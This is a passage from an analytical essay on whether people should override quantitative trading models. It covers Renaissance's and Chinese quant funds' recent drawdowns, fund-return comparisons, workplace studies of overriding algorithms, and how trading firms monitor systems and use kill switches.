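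Comparisons with other firms don't show whether stepping in would have helped. Aurum, which tracks 480 quantitative hedge funds, put their average loss through October at about 8.4%, and 16.3% for those running market-neutral stock strategies. Renaissance did worse than that. D. E. Shaw, whose executives had described frequently overruling their algorithms, gained about 15% in its Composite fund and 23% in Oculus. But it also runs a lot of money in strategies where people pick the trades, and the gains may have come from those strategies rather than from the overruling. Two Sigma, which stayed away from hybrid strategies, had one fund down 23% and another up 5%, too wide a range to support a conclusion about its approach.

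Investors have probably withdrawn a good deal of money from RIEF. The fund had nearly $36bn at the beginning of 2020 and just under $20bn by late 2025, according to Institutional Investor (2025). A 20% loss accounts for only about $7bn of that drop, and the fund gained 22.7% in 2024. A firm that stands by its models through a long drawdown may lose clients before the models recover.

### October and November 2025

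RIEF's next crisis was much shorter. The fund lost 5.1% in July 2025, its second losing month in a row, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month amid quant headwinds* (2025). In October it lost 14.39%, as Institutional Investor reported, and the smaller Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) lost 15.6%. Both funds recovered most of their October losses in November, when RIEF gained 12.65% and RIDA more than 12%, according to Taub's *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025).

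InvestmentNews cites Goldman Sachs as finding that most systematic funds, unlike Renaissance, finished October 2025 flat after early declines. In August 2007, Brown could point to other quant funds dumping the same stocks as a reason to expect a rebound, but anyone at Renaissance who wanted to hold firm in October 2025 had less evidence of that kind.

The trouble came partly from meme stocks, according to *Renaissance Reconsiders Its “Ignore the Noise” Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*, an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net that summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. These are shares, often in small companies, that amateur investors buy together after discussing them online. A fund that shorts such a company because its model rates the stock as overpriced can lose heavily even if the model is correct. A short position grows as it loses money, unlike a purchase. If a fund shorts $1m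 of stock and the price doubles, it has lost $1m and its short position is now $2m. Short sellers who can't bear this buy the stock back, which pushes the price up further.

It isn't public whether anyone at Renaissance cut positions during October. The size of the rebound suggests the firm kept most of them. If RIEF had been running at half size in November, its usual portfolio would have needed to gain about 25% for the fund to make 12.65%.

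The table shows what RIEF would have returned over the two months at different levels of exposure, assuming that a fund at half exposure earns half the return and that changing exposure costs nothing.

| Exposure in October | Exposure in November | Return over the two months |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | −3.6% |
| Full | Half | −9.0% |
| Full | None | −14.4% |
| Half | Half | −1.3% |
| Half | Full | +4.5% |

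A manager who halved the fund's positions at the end of October would have turned a loss of 3.6% into one of about 9.0%, a difference of a little over $1.2bn on a fund of just under $20bn. Halving them at the end of September would have helped, even if she had never restored them. But she would not yet have had an October loss to alarm her, so she would have needed foresight or a standing habit of borrowing less.

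She couldn't have known on 31 October how the fund would perform in November. Suppose she expected either a gain of 12.65% or a second loss of 14.39%. Halving the fund would then have raised its expected value only if she put the chance of a second loss above 47%. She would also have been under less pressure from lenders than the funds of 2007. The firm expects RIEF's borrowing to average about 2.5 times its capital in the long term. If the ratio was 2.5 at the start of October and nobody traded, the loss would have raised it to about 2.9, well below the ratios that forced sales in 2007.

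The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Institutional Investor reported that RIEF was down 7.5% for the year at the end of October. A gain of 12.65% from there would put it up 4.2% for the year, but Taub reports a gain of only 2.34%. The October estimate may have been revised, or the figures may refer to different classes of investor, who pay different fees. The results in the table could therefore be off by a percentage point or two, but this doesn't change their order.

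### A fix for meme stocks, and the record since

The HedgeCo.Net summary says Renaissance was exploring changes to parts of its trading models after the episode. Defenders of the pure rule would deal with any recurring event this way, by changing the model. The summary lists controls that quant firms might use, such as caps on position size, limits on the cost of borrowing a stock and indicators of a coming squeeze, but warns that these can also weaken good signals.

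Suppose a fund shorts $1m of stock in each of 200 small companies. In 195 cases the price ends up 10% lower, which earns the fund $19.5m. The other five become meme stocks and quadruple, which costs it $15m. A rule that closes any short once the stock has risen 50% would cut the loss on the five meme stocks to $2.5m, if the fund can buy the shares back at that price. But some of the other 195 stocks will also rise 50% before they fall, and closing each of those shorts turns a $100,000 gain into a $500,000 loss. The rule saves money overall if this happens no more than 20 times.

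Researchers can count the false alarms in years of price data, but they have far fewer true alarms to study. Amateur investors have coordinated like this for only a few years, and the next squeeze may differ from earlier ones.

Exploring a change doesn't mean Renaissance adopted one, and the funds' later returns can't show whether it did. The two largest Renaissance funds were down roughly 4% each by 9 January 2026, according to an HSBC report relayed in Briefly's *Renaissance, Schonfeld, and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants* (2026). RIEF was still down for the year at the end of June, but a 9.2% gain in July put it up 4.5% for the year, while RIDA was up 14%, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that RIEF gained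 another 6% in October, the anniversary of the bad month, which put it up 12.3% for the year and RIDA up 22.4%. It also reports that many other quantitative funds lost about 1% that month.

These good results could mean that Renaissance fixed its models, or that it left them alone and market conditions improved. If a change added two percentage points a year to the returns of a fund with 10% volatility, it would take about a century to distinguish the improvement from luck at the usual level of statistical confidence, using annual returns alone. Renaissance could find out much sooner by running the old model on paper alongside the new one, but outsiders can't make that comparison.

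### China: the authorities step in

In February 2024, Chinese quantitative funds had to decide what to do with their models after the state had changed how the market worked. Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied* reconstructs the episode from the managers' letters to investors. Many of the funds promised to beat a stock index, and had done so partly by quietly buying smaller companies outside it. When small stocks began to slump at the start of the year, some investors withdrew and the funds had to sell. The falls triggered losses on popular derivatives known as "snowballs", and brokers responded by dumping index futures. This made hedging more expensive for market-neutral funds, some with leverage of up to 300%, and they sold too.

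Up to this point, the episode closely resembled August 2007, and Man Group made the same comparison. But then government-led funds started buying exchange-traded funds to prop up the market. The purchases lifted the stocks in certain indexes and left most others behind. In the week to 8 February, the CSI 500 index rose by almost 13%, and only 11% of mainland shares did better. A fund that spread its money over 2,000 stocks, as many of High-Flyer's products did, had almost no chance of keeping up.

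Regulators also curbed share lending, which pushed up the prices of stocks that some managers had shorted. They restricted selling by one type of leveraged market-neutral product, whose managers cut their positions once allowed to. In effect, the regulators were overriding these models from outside, because the funds couldn't make sales that the models signaled. Mingxi Capital, a Shanghai manager, wrote that its models "switched from doing it right to getting it wrong repeatedly". Over two weeks, the leading managers trailed the CSI 500 by an average of 12 percentage points.

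Managers including Qilin and Lingjun told investors that they had used the week-long public holiday that followed to upgrade their models. Yanfu, whose founder used to work at Two Sigma, said it had avoided any human intervention because it expected its advantage over the index to return naturally, as it had after earlier downturns.

An upgrade made in a week is formally a model change, but it closely resembles an override. The researchers were reacting to a shock that had just cost them money, and they could test their revisions only on past data, which included little or nothing like the new restrictions. Yanfu's earlier downturns gave only limited support for waiting. They were evidence that its models recover when a market calms down by itself, but this time part of the damage came from official purchases and selling bans that the authorities could repeat at will. Yanfu reported that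 some of its products had "rebounded significantly" on 8 February, but that was a single day, and the firm was asking clients to "hold firmly" in the same letter. The article was published too soon afterwards to compare how the upgraded and untouched models did over the following months.

Yanfu also thought the chances of a repeat were "very small". In July 2026, less than two and a half years later, China's long-only quant funds lost an average of about 16%. The trigger this time was a worldwide sell-off of shares linked to artificial intelligence, but crowded trades again made the losses worse. *China’s quant funds snap back in sign of resilience after rout*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times, describes one firm that deliberately held firm. The model at Mingshi, in Shanghai, favoured technology stocks, which had served the firm well until July. Mingshi told investors that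 it didn't override the model during the rout, even though the model was buying more technology shares. Its main stock-picking strategy then gained 16.6% in the first week of August. By the middle of the month it was up 25.4% for the year, the best of 65 funds that one broker tracked.

Mingshi concluded that its result "reaffirmed the essence of quant". A gain of 16.6% is enough to undo a loss of about 14%, but the article doesn't give the size of Mingshi's July loss. Fewer than 8% of quant long-only funds had made back their July losses by 7 August, compared with 13.5% of all Chinese hedge funds, so Mingshi's recovery was not typical. Some of the funds that hadn't recovered may also have left their models alone. Without knowing which ones did, it is impossible to tell whether Mingshi recovered because it left its model alone or because it happened to hold the stocks that rose most.

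Waiting is also easier for a fund with no lenders. News Anyway reported that in the same month Situational Awareness, a $45bn American technology fund run by people rather than models, lost 67% and had to sell most of its listed shares to repay its banks. Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%. Unlike Mingshi, it could no longer choose to wait, whatever its managers believed about the shares.

### Which cases become public

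Mingshi sent its letter after the rebound. If it had suffered another large loss in August, the firm would have had little reason to advertise its refusal to intervene, and a journalist would have had less reason to cite it. Suppose 100 managers leave their models alone in 100 separate routs, and prices rebound in half of them. If 20 of the lucky managers talk about it afterwards and only two of the unlucky ones do, 20 of the 22 public stories will support holding firm, although it worked in only half the routs. The same bias affects stories about stepping in, such as D. E. Shaw's cuts after Crimea and the Volkswagen scandal.

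Brown's stories have a similar problem. He is the only source here for what happened inside Renaissance in 2000, 2008 and 2010, and he was recalling events from 13 to 23 years earlier. He is unusually willing to admit mistakes, but he chose episodes that make good stories, and his interviewer had asked about famous crises. An executive who trimmed a position on an ordinary day and cost the fund 0.1% probably won't remember it or be asked about it.

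Outsiders can't identify the unpublicized cases from a fund's holdings either. Renaissance cut its stake in Nvidia by more than 99% in the third quarter of 2026, before the chipmaker's shares fell sharply, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies cuts Nvidia stake ahead of $500m share price rout*. As with the copper position, the sale alone doesn't show whether a model, a coded limit or a person caused it. Large American managers have to list their holdings only as they stand at the end of each quarter, and they don't have to give reasons. If someone at Renaissance had blocked all trading in Nvidia for a week in August and then lifted the block, the filing could have looked the same.

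## Measured effects: fund returns, experiments and workplace data

Statistics on many funds or decisions are less affected than anecdotes by which stories people choose to tell. Researchers have compared the returns of thousands of systematic and discretionary funds, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of overrides from everything else a fund does. Studies of sales forecasting, hiring and shop stocking record individual overrides, but it isn't clear how far their results apply to hedge funds.

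### Systematic against discretionary hedge funds

Harvey and colleagues asked whether investors who avoid systematic funds are right to do so. They started with 9,137 funds in a commercial database, with returns from June 1996 to December 2014. Of these, 6,955 traded mainly shares and 2,182 were "macro" funds, which trade whole markets such as currencies, bonds and commodities. The researchers kept funds that had since closed and dropped returns that funds had added retrospectively when they joined the database. Otherwise, many failures and poor early records would have been missing, and hedge funds in general would have looked too good.

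The researchers sorted the funds by words in their descriptions, which they chose using the database's own labels for macro funds as a guide. A fund counted as systematic if its description contained "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system", even as part of a longer word, and as discretionary otherwise. The rule identified only 68% of the macro funds labelled systematic in the database, and it also counted 18% of those labelled discretionary as systematic. Harvey and colleagues think many of the 32% it missed were partly systematic. Their macro results were similar when they used the database's labels, but they couldn't make the same check for share funds, which had no such labels.

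They then adjusted each group's returns for risk:

risk-adjusted return = group's return − the sum of (sensitivity to each factor × that factor's return)

A factor is a simple strategy that was already well known in 1996, such as holding US shares or buying cheap stocks and shorting expensive ones. One factor is buying options that pay off when US shares move sharply in either direction. These options lose money on average because buyers pay for the protection, so a fund that behaves like them gets credit for protecting its investors. That credit was 3.2 percentage points a year for the systematic macro funds and 1.3 points for the discretionary ones.

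The table gives yearly figures for the average fund in each group, above cash and after fees. The last column is the risk-adjusted return divided by its volatility.

| Group | Return before adjustment | Risk-adjusted return | Volatility of the adjusted return | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
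| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Among macro funds, the systematic group earned about 3.3 percentage points a year more after the adjustment, but with twice the volatility. The difference was not statistically significant. Among equity funds, there was almost no difference.

The macro result also depends on which factors went into the adjustment. Harvey and colleagues left out trend following in futures markets because researchers documented it much later than 1996. Many systematic macro funds are trend followers, so some of their 4.85% may be what a simple trend rule would have earned. Leaving out that factor is fair for judging whether investors did well in these funds, but less useful for judging the managers' skill.

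All four researchers had ties to Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Three had worked there, and the fourth, Harvey, had advised it since 2005. Their conclusion that distrust of systematic funds is not justified suits the firm. However, they claim only a near-tie, which is modest given their interest, and they warn readers not to infer that systematic funds are intrinsically superior.

The choice of fund mattered more than the choice of group. Within each of the four groups, a fund a quarter of the way down the ranking beat one three-quarters of the way down by 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk. Some of that gap could come from how funds handle overrides, but it could also come from their models, costs and luck.

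### Mutual funds, recessions and mixed approaches

According to CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (2022), Simona Abis compared quantitative and discretionary US equity mutual funds between 2000 and 2017. She concluded that the quantitative funds did better except during recessions, when the discretionary funds did.

The discretionary managers who did well in recessions were running their own portfolios, so the comparison does not show that they would have improved a model by intervening in a crisis. The result also rests on only two US recessions, in 2001 and from late 2007 to 2009. Mutual funds generally borrow and short much less than hedge funds, which removes most of the danger of a forced sale. Harvey and colleagues object that an earlier version of the study treated the word "quantitative" as a sign of a fund run by machine.

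Sorting funds into two groups leaves no place for those that mix the approaches. *Man vs. Machine* would have counted D. E. Shaw's hybrid strategies as systematic if their description contained the word "model", and as discretionary if it contained none of the six words. *Systematic and Discretionary Hedge Funds* (Chuang and Kuan, 2019) used a trained classifier, but it also had only two categories.

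In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) find that managers' ability to combine machine learning with human expertise contributes to performance that lasts over long horizons and in different market conditions. The finding doesn't distinguish between ways of combining them. A manager might choose the model's inputs, decide how much money it gets or veto its trades, and only the veto is an override. Managers who combine the two well may also be better managers in other ways.

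None of these studies can isolate the effect of overrides, because they compare different kinds of funds rather than the same model with and without intervention. If the models at systematic funds would have earned 6% a year on their own and overrides lowered returns by 1 point, the funds would report 5%. They would also report 5% if the models would have earned 4% and overrides added 1 point. Comparing that 5% with the returns of discretionary funds therefore can't show whether overrides helped or hurt.

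The figures are also too imprecise to reveal a small effect. The gap that Harvey and colleagues report between the two groups of share funds, and its statistical significance, imply that the true gap could plausibly have been as much as 2 points a year in either direction. If a quarter of the systematic funds had lost 1 point a year through bad overrides, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.25 points.

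### Sales forecasts: a log of every adjustment

Quant funds keep their records of overrides and the results private, but companies that make and sell ordinary goods have similar records. Software forecasts next month's sales of a product, a planner can change the forecast, and the company later learns how much it sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts and outcomes from four companies.

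*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same research, identifies the four companies as a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. On average they adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food company adjusted 91%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told the researchers that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early because they tire as the meeting goes on.

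Excluding the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes some courage, and a planner who makes one usually has solid information, such as a coming sales promotion that the software doesn't account for. These are broken-leg cases of the kind Meehl described. Planners often seemed to make small changes to show that they were still doing their job.

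Downward changes were also much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. In one of the article's examples, the software forecasts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The change increases the error from about 3% to about 12%. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, their planners would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points. That figure overstates the benefit, since the researchers found the pattern in the same data they used to measure it.

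Fildes and Goodwin blame the bad upward changes on optimism, some of which the planners picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. A fund manager in a crisis is more likely to be too frightened than too hopeful, and her errors may mostly be cuts, so this evidence doesn't support cutting positions at quant funds. More generally, people's overrides tend to be wrong in a consistent direction, which a firm can discover by keeping a log.

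Upward changes more than doubled the retailer's average error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, rather than the most likely level of sales, so they aimed high. It is easy to misjudge a fund manager's decision in the same way. If she halves the positions to stay clear of the lenders' limits, scoring her decision only by the profit it gave up doesn't measure whether it achieved that aim.

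But the retailer's planners had never decided how often it was acceptable to run out of stock, so nobody could tell whether they were doing that job well either. A fund that calls a cut prudent without having set the chance of ruin it will accept has the same problem.

Companies also had trouble recording why they intervened. In a separate survey of forecasters, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively.

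### Hiring: the managers who overruled the test most

Overrides are harder to judge in hiring than in sales forecasting. A planner who changes a sales forecast soon finds out whether she was right, but a company never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) got round part of this problem in *Discretion in Hiring*.

"Discretion in Hiring" examines 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). The firms' HR managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants once the test was in use. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, since half the workers left within 99 days and the firms had paid to train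 them.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with its help stayed about 25% longer. So managers who overruled the test were going against useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing her exceptions by the most she could have made with those applicants, and the average was 22%. Managers with higher exception rates ended up with worse workers. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher, about 10 percentage points, her hires stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most often should have ended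 up with the best workers.

The managers might have been giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. The researchers also had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that frequent exceptions improved it.

Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so how long they stayed could be compared more directly with how long the people chosen ahead of them stayed. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers had chosen a red, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer. The largest overrides therefore had the worst results, unlike in the sales forecasts, where the largest changes did best.

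The reasons behind the overrides may explain the difference. A planner who makes a large change to a forecast has often learned of a specific event. A hiring manager always has an impression from an interview, useful or not, and can use it to justify hiring an applicant rated red. If this is right, the size of a manager's disagreement with a model is a poor guide to whether she should override it, and a fund should ask what information she has that the model lacks.

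The data are observational, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways from those who made few. The data also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes refused offers a less likely explanation. The results do not show that every exception was a mistake, because a firm could have some managers who make a few good exceptions and others who make many bad ones.

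### Shops and courts

The cleanest measurement comes from an experiment at a car-parts retailer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested what happened when merchants could overrule a data-driven tool that flagged products certain shops should stop selling. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the shops, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest. Because the shops were chosen at random, the merchants could not have done worse simply by getting the harder cases.

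The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to learn from for newer products, while a merchant may know which cars are reaching the age at which they need the part.

The nearest equivalent at a quant fund would be a newly listed company or a futures contract that started trading last year. A person's knowledge should help more there than in copper, where a model has decades of prices. But a fund can also write a rule for such cases, such as taking smaller positions in any market with less than three years of data.

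A study of bail decisions gives quant funds some reason to doubt that their staff would override models better than hiring managers and merchants, who are not highly trained experts in prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than by picking cases at random.

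Judges are experienced and decide such cases routinely, so being good at a job doesn't guarantee skill in overruling a model. But about one judge in ten did not do worse, and an average across a fund's staff could likewise hide someone whose vetoes are worth having. That person is hard to identify because it takes a long record of decisions to tell skill from luck.

These studies provide little evidence about the most glaring faults, which are too rare to affect an average over thousands of routine decisions. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a pricing algorithm that tracked competitors' prices until it listed a textbook at $23 million. They also mention an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at those prices would have rightly stopped the sale. The same person might still lower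 profits by adjusting prices that merely seemed a little high.

### Losing faith after seeing a mistake

People may also override a model for reasons unrelated to what they know. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not watched, even if they had seen it forecast better than a person. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the same reaction helps explain why some investors avoid systematic funds, which in 2014 made up 31% of the hedge funds in their data but managed only 26% of the money.

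A trading model would constantly give such people reason to abandon it. If it is right on 52% of its trades, someone who watches it make 100 trades in a day will typically see about 48 mistakes, each of which loses money. Quant fund staff know this and have chosen to work with models, so they are probably more tolerant of mistakes than the participants were. An unfamiliar kind of mistake is more worrying, because someone who has calmly accepted thousands of small losses may still abandon the model after one that looks stupid.

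The same three researchers found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a very small amount. Participants seemed to want some control over the result.

A fund could use this finding to protect its model. Suppose its staff may change any position by up to 5%, and these changes cost the fund 0.1% a year. Without that freedom, they would lose patience once a decade and switch the model off for a year in which it would have earned 8%. That would cost an average of 0.8% a year, so the fund is better off allowing the changes. The planners who adjusted their sales forecasts to show they were still doing their job may have wanted the same reassurance, though their adjustments took up a lot of meeting time.

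It is unclear whether this would work during heavy losses, when it matters most. The participants were choosing whether to use an algorithm in an experiment, and they weren't watching a fund lose a fifth of its value. A manager who is content with 5% changes in an ordinary month may want to make much larger ones in a week like the one in August 2007.

### How far the results carry over to trading

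In one respect, quant funds are better placed to measure their overrides than any of these organisations. A fund that blocks a purchase of copper can look up how the price moved afterwards, whereas an employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have performed.

The fund could go further and copy the car-parts retailer. When staff flag trades, a program would randomly block only half of them. Comparing the two halves would show what the vetoes are worth, including the effects of real orders on prices. Companies do allow this kind of research on systems in daily use. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers can override them, to measure how the managers' interventions affect the business. A fund would have to exempt obvious faults, such as a wrong price, to avoid letting known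 errors through at random.

However, plentiful feedback on vetoes is of limited help. A planner who forecasts sales of 650 and sees 580 learns how far off the forecast was, but a manager who blocks a purchase and then sees the price drop learns very little, because that happens nearly half the time anyway. It can therefore take thousands of flagged trades to establish whether someone's vetoes beat the break-even condition. Daily results may even mislead staff by giving them vivid examples of success long before there is enough evidence to judge.

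A planner's knowledge of a coming sales promotion also remains useful when everyone else in the company has it, whereas news is worth little to a trader once the price reflects it.

How much an override can help also depends on the quality of the model. At some of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin visited, planners fitted the software to only the last six months of sales, and at one they discarded anything older than three years without testing whether it was useful. Forecasts built on so little data should be easy to improve, yet the planners managed only a modest gain overall. Quant funds put far more effort into their models, so their staff should have less room to improve on them in ordinary conditions.

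The workplace studies are evidence against everyday vetoes at a quant fund, except when someone has found a fault in the data or knows of a specific event that the model omits and the price doesn't yet reflect. The studies were not designed to evaluate the large, rare interventions that can decide whether a fund survives.

One crisis decision can outweigh thousands of small overrides, so a fund could draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete log. Suppose that over ten years 2,500 small overrides cost the fund 10% of its capital, while halving its positions once in a crisis saves it 20%. A researcher who sampled the log would find almost only harmful overrides and might advise the fund to ban them all. The fund should ban the small overrides but keep the power to make the large one, and it can't learn the need for that exception from its log.

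Pooling the records of many firms wouldn't solve the problem. If 100 funds shared thirty years of complete logs covering six market crises, and every fund had cut its positions in each crisis, researchers would have 600 decisions to study. But the funds would have held similar positions and faced the same rebound or further losses, so in each crisis nearly all of them would have been right or wrong together. If cutting had proved right in four of the six crises, the evidence would be about as strong as four heads in six coin tosses, and a fair coin gives at least that many heads about a third of the time.

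## What human review looks like from inside

On most days, the people who review a quant fund's models override nothing. They check data, compare records, answer alerts and phone brokers, and little of this work shows up in return statistics or crisis stories. Sociologists have studied this work more closely than most outsiders. Christian Borch, Kristian Bondo Hansen, Bo Hee Min and their colleagues interviewed people across the automated trading industry between 2017 and 2020. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses 189 of these interviews, from 141 institutions that included hedge funds, banks and firms trading their own money. Most lasted about an hour, long enough to learn how people say they handle a fault but not to count how often they step in.

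### An ordinary day

A stock fund might hold 2,000 positions and use a model that trades throughout the day. Before the market opens, a program compares each new price with the previous one and with a second supplier's figure, and flags 30 stocks. A data analyst finds that 26 have moved on real news, three companies have split their shares, and one price is missing a digit. She corrects the last four prices and lets the rest through. She reviews the model's inputs and may never see the trades that her corrections change.

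A colleague compares the model's target positions with those the brokers report. If the target was 10,000 shares and the fund owns 9,000, an order may not have filled, a record may be missing, or someone may have sold shares by hand. This is one of the few routine checks that can reveal an override nobody wrote down.

Once trading starts, staff also have to watch for late data. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012), written for a British government project, covered 14 senior people. It found that firms stop an algorithm when the market no longer fits its model or when its data arrive late. Late data are much easier to check for than a poor fit. High-frequency firms, which trade within fractions of a second, buy fast price feeds directly from the exchanges and compare them with a slower public feed. If the two disagree, the fast prices may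 be wrong, and the code stops trading.

In the flash crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public data ran more than 20 seconds late on average for several stocks, and many firms' systems paused automatically. A coded check of this kind may have triggered Renaissance's pause that day. Regulators and later researchers disagree about how much the pauses worsened the crash. Min and Borch think the pauses mattered, because each cautious firm that withdrew left fewer buyers in a falling market. A reviewer at one firm can't see that effect when she decides whether to stop trading.

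Checking the data isn't enough to judge whether the market still fits the model, so people often phone others in the market. Beunza and colleagues found that traders ask brokers and exchange staff for a general sense of the market, and rely on trusted former colleagues for sensitive information, such as who is involved in a crisis. In August 2007, knowing that other funds were dumping the same stocks would have been better evidence than anything in a fund's own price data.

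Some alerts come from outside the fund. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) describes the clearing division of a large European bank, which settles and finances its clients' trades. It handles eight to ten million transactions a day. Its risk team built a machine-learning model that flags departures from each client's usual behaviour. If a client that normally trades once a second sends 10,000 trades in a second, the head of the team calls to ask whether it has changed its strategy. He can't judge whether the trades are good, because he doesn't know the strategy. But the bank can demand more collateral after a loss, so a fund has good reason to take his call.

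An analyst may exclude a stock because of news. Michael Hunstad, the quantitative chief at Northern Trust Asset Management, told Institutional Investor that people can react to events such as the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX well before historical financial data reflect them. If an analyst at the imaginary stock fund excludes an aircraft maker after such news, the analyst still has to decide whether to exclude its suppliers, what to do with the shares the fund already owns, and when to put the company back on the list.

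Hunstad also said that portfolio managers' decisions produce a third of the excess returns of one of the firm's strategies, which buys shares in small companies. Few firms estimate the value of human choices in a quantitative process. But this estimate is from a firm that sells the strategy, and it comes without an explanation of how the firm separated the managers' contribution from the model's.

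Human traders execute some of the orders, but software may decide which ones. *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a profile of Man AHL for the 2018 Risk Awards, describes a floor-to-ceiling screen in its London office that showed trades and how each was being executed. A machine-learning program chose among the firm's own algorithms, outside dealers' algorithms and the human trading desk. It used Thompson sampling, which gives each route a share of the orders equal to the estimated probability that it is the best. If past results give the desk a 10% chance of being best for a certain kind of order, the desk gets about one such order in ten. The traders' job was to get a good price for the orders they received, and the profile doesn't mention them questioning whether the fund should make a trade.

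### Half an hour at Tyler Capital

Min and Borch give an unusually full account of an escalation at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. The firm trades its own money at high frequency, mainly in futures, and is not a hedge fund. It has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. The researchers interviewed 18 people there, made three visits and read 324 pages of internal documents.

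In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that linked the firm to America. The firm's trading server was in the Chicago exchange's data centre, so the system kept trading normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely. They received an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with engineers, the network supplier and the exchange, turned on a slower manual monitoring tool, and assessed the cause and the danger. He decided that the manual tool wasn't good enough and activated the kill switch. The process took almost 30 minutes.

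The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff checked the system, reconciled every order with extra care and ran a backup network for another twelve hours. They recorded their decisions in an incident report and later met to examine the cause, the effect on the business and their own response.

Firms like Tyler routinely press the kill switch after excessive losses, but Tyler did it only because people couldn't see what the system was doing. A firm can write that condition down in advance and apply it without judging the trades or deciding whether the model is broken.

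Min and Borch point out that 30 minutes is a long time in automated trading. At 200 orders a second, a faulty system could send 360,000 orders while people conferred. The researchers expect most firms would react much faster if the trading itself failed, but only coded limits are quick enough to stop the first burst of bad orders, because a procedure that involves several people takes too long. At a trend follower that holds copper for months, a half-hour delay would usually cost little.

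In the autumn of 2018, Tyler hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster. In the scenario, several failures combined to build up huge positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was defective. Tyler's staff had to relax some of the trading system's controls to make the scenario possible. They then faced the kind of questions regulators would ask. The lawyers called Tyler's protections "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring.

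A drill like this partly addresses Simons's objection that nobody can backtest the boss's decisions, because it tests people as well as code. But one drill provides very little data, and people behave differently when they know no money is at stake.

The researchers think Tyler has gone further than most firms in guarding against failures, so other firms are probably less thorough. Tyler's managers agreed to let the researchers name the firm and hoped to set an industry standard, which gave them a reason to look careful. But the researchers checked what people told them against documents and their own observation, and staff were open about incidents the firm had failed to prevent.

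### Who sees trades and who sees totals

Traders see individual orders, while risk staff and senior managers mostly see totals, such as how much the fund has borrowed or how much it owns in each industry. Jonathan White of Rosenberg Equities, a quantitative arm of AXA Investment Managers, told Institutional Investor that his firm checks whether whole portfolios have the intended exposures and behave as expected, and looks for "unexpected pockets of risk".

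A person who sees only one order often can't tell what it is for. An order to buy $50,000 of a carmaker's stock may only be there to balance a short position in a rival. If a trader blocks it because the carmaker has had bad news, he leaves the fund with an unintended bet against the car industry.

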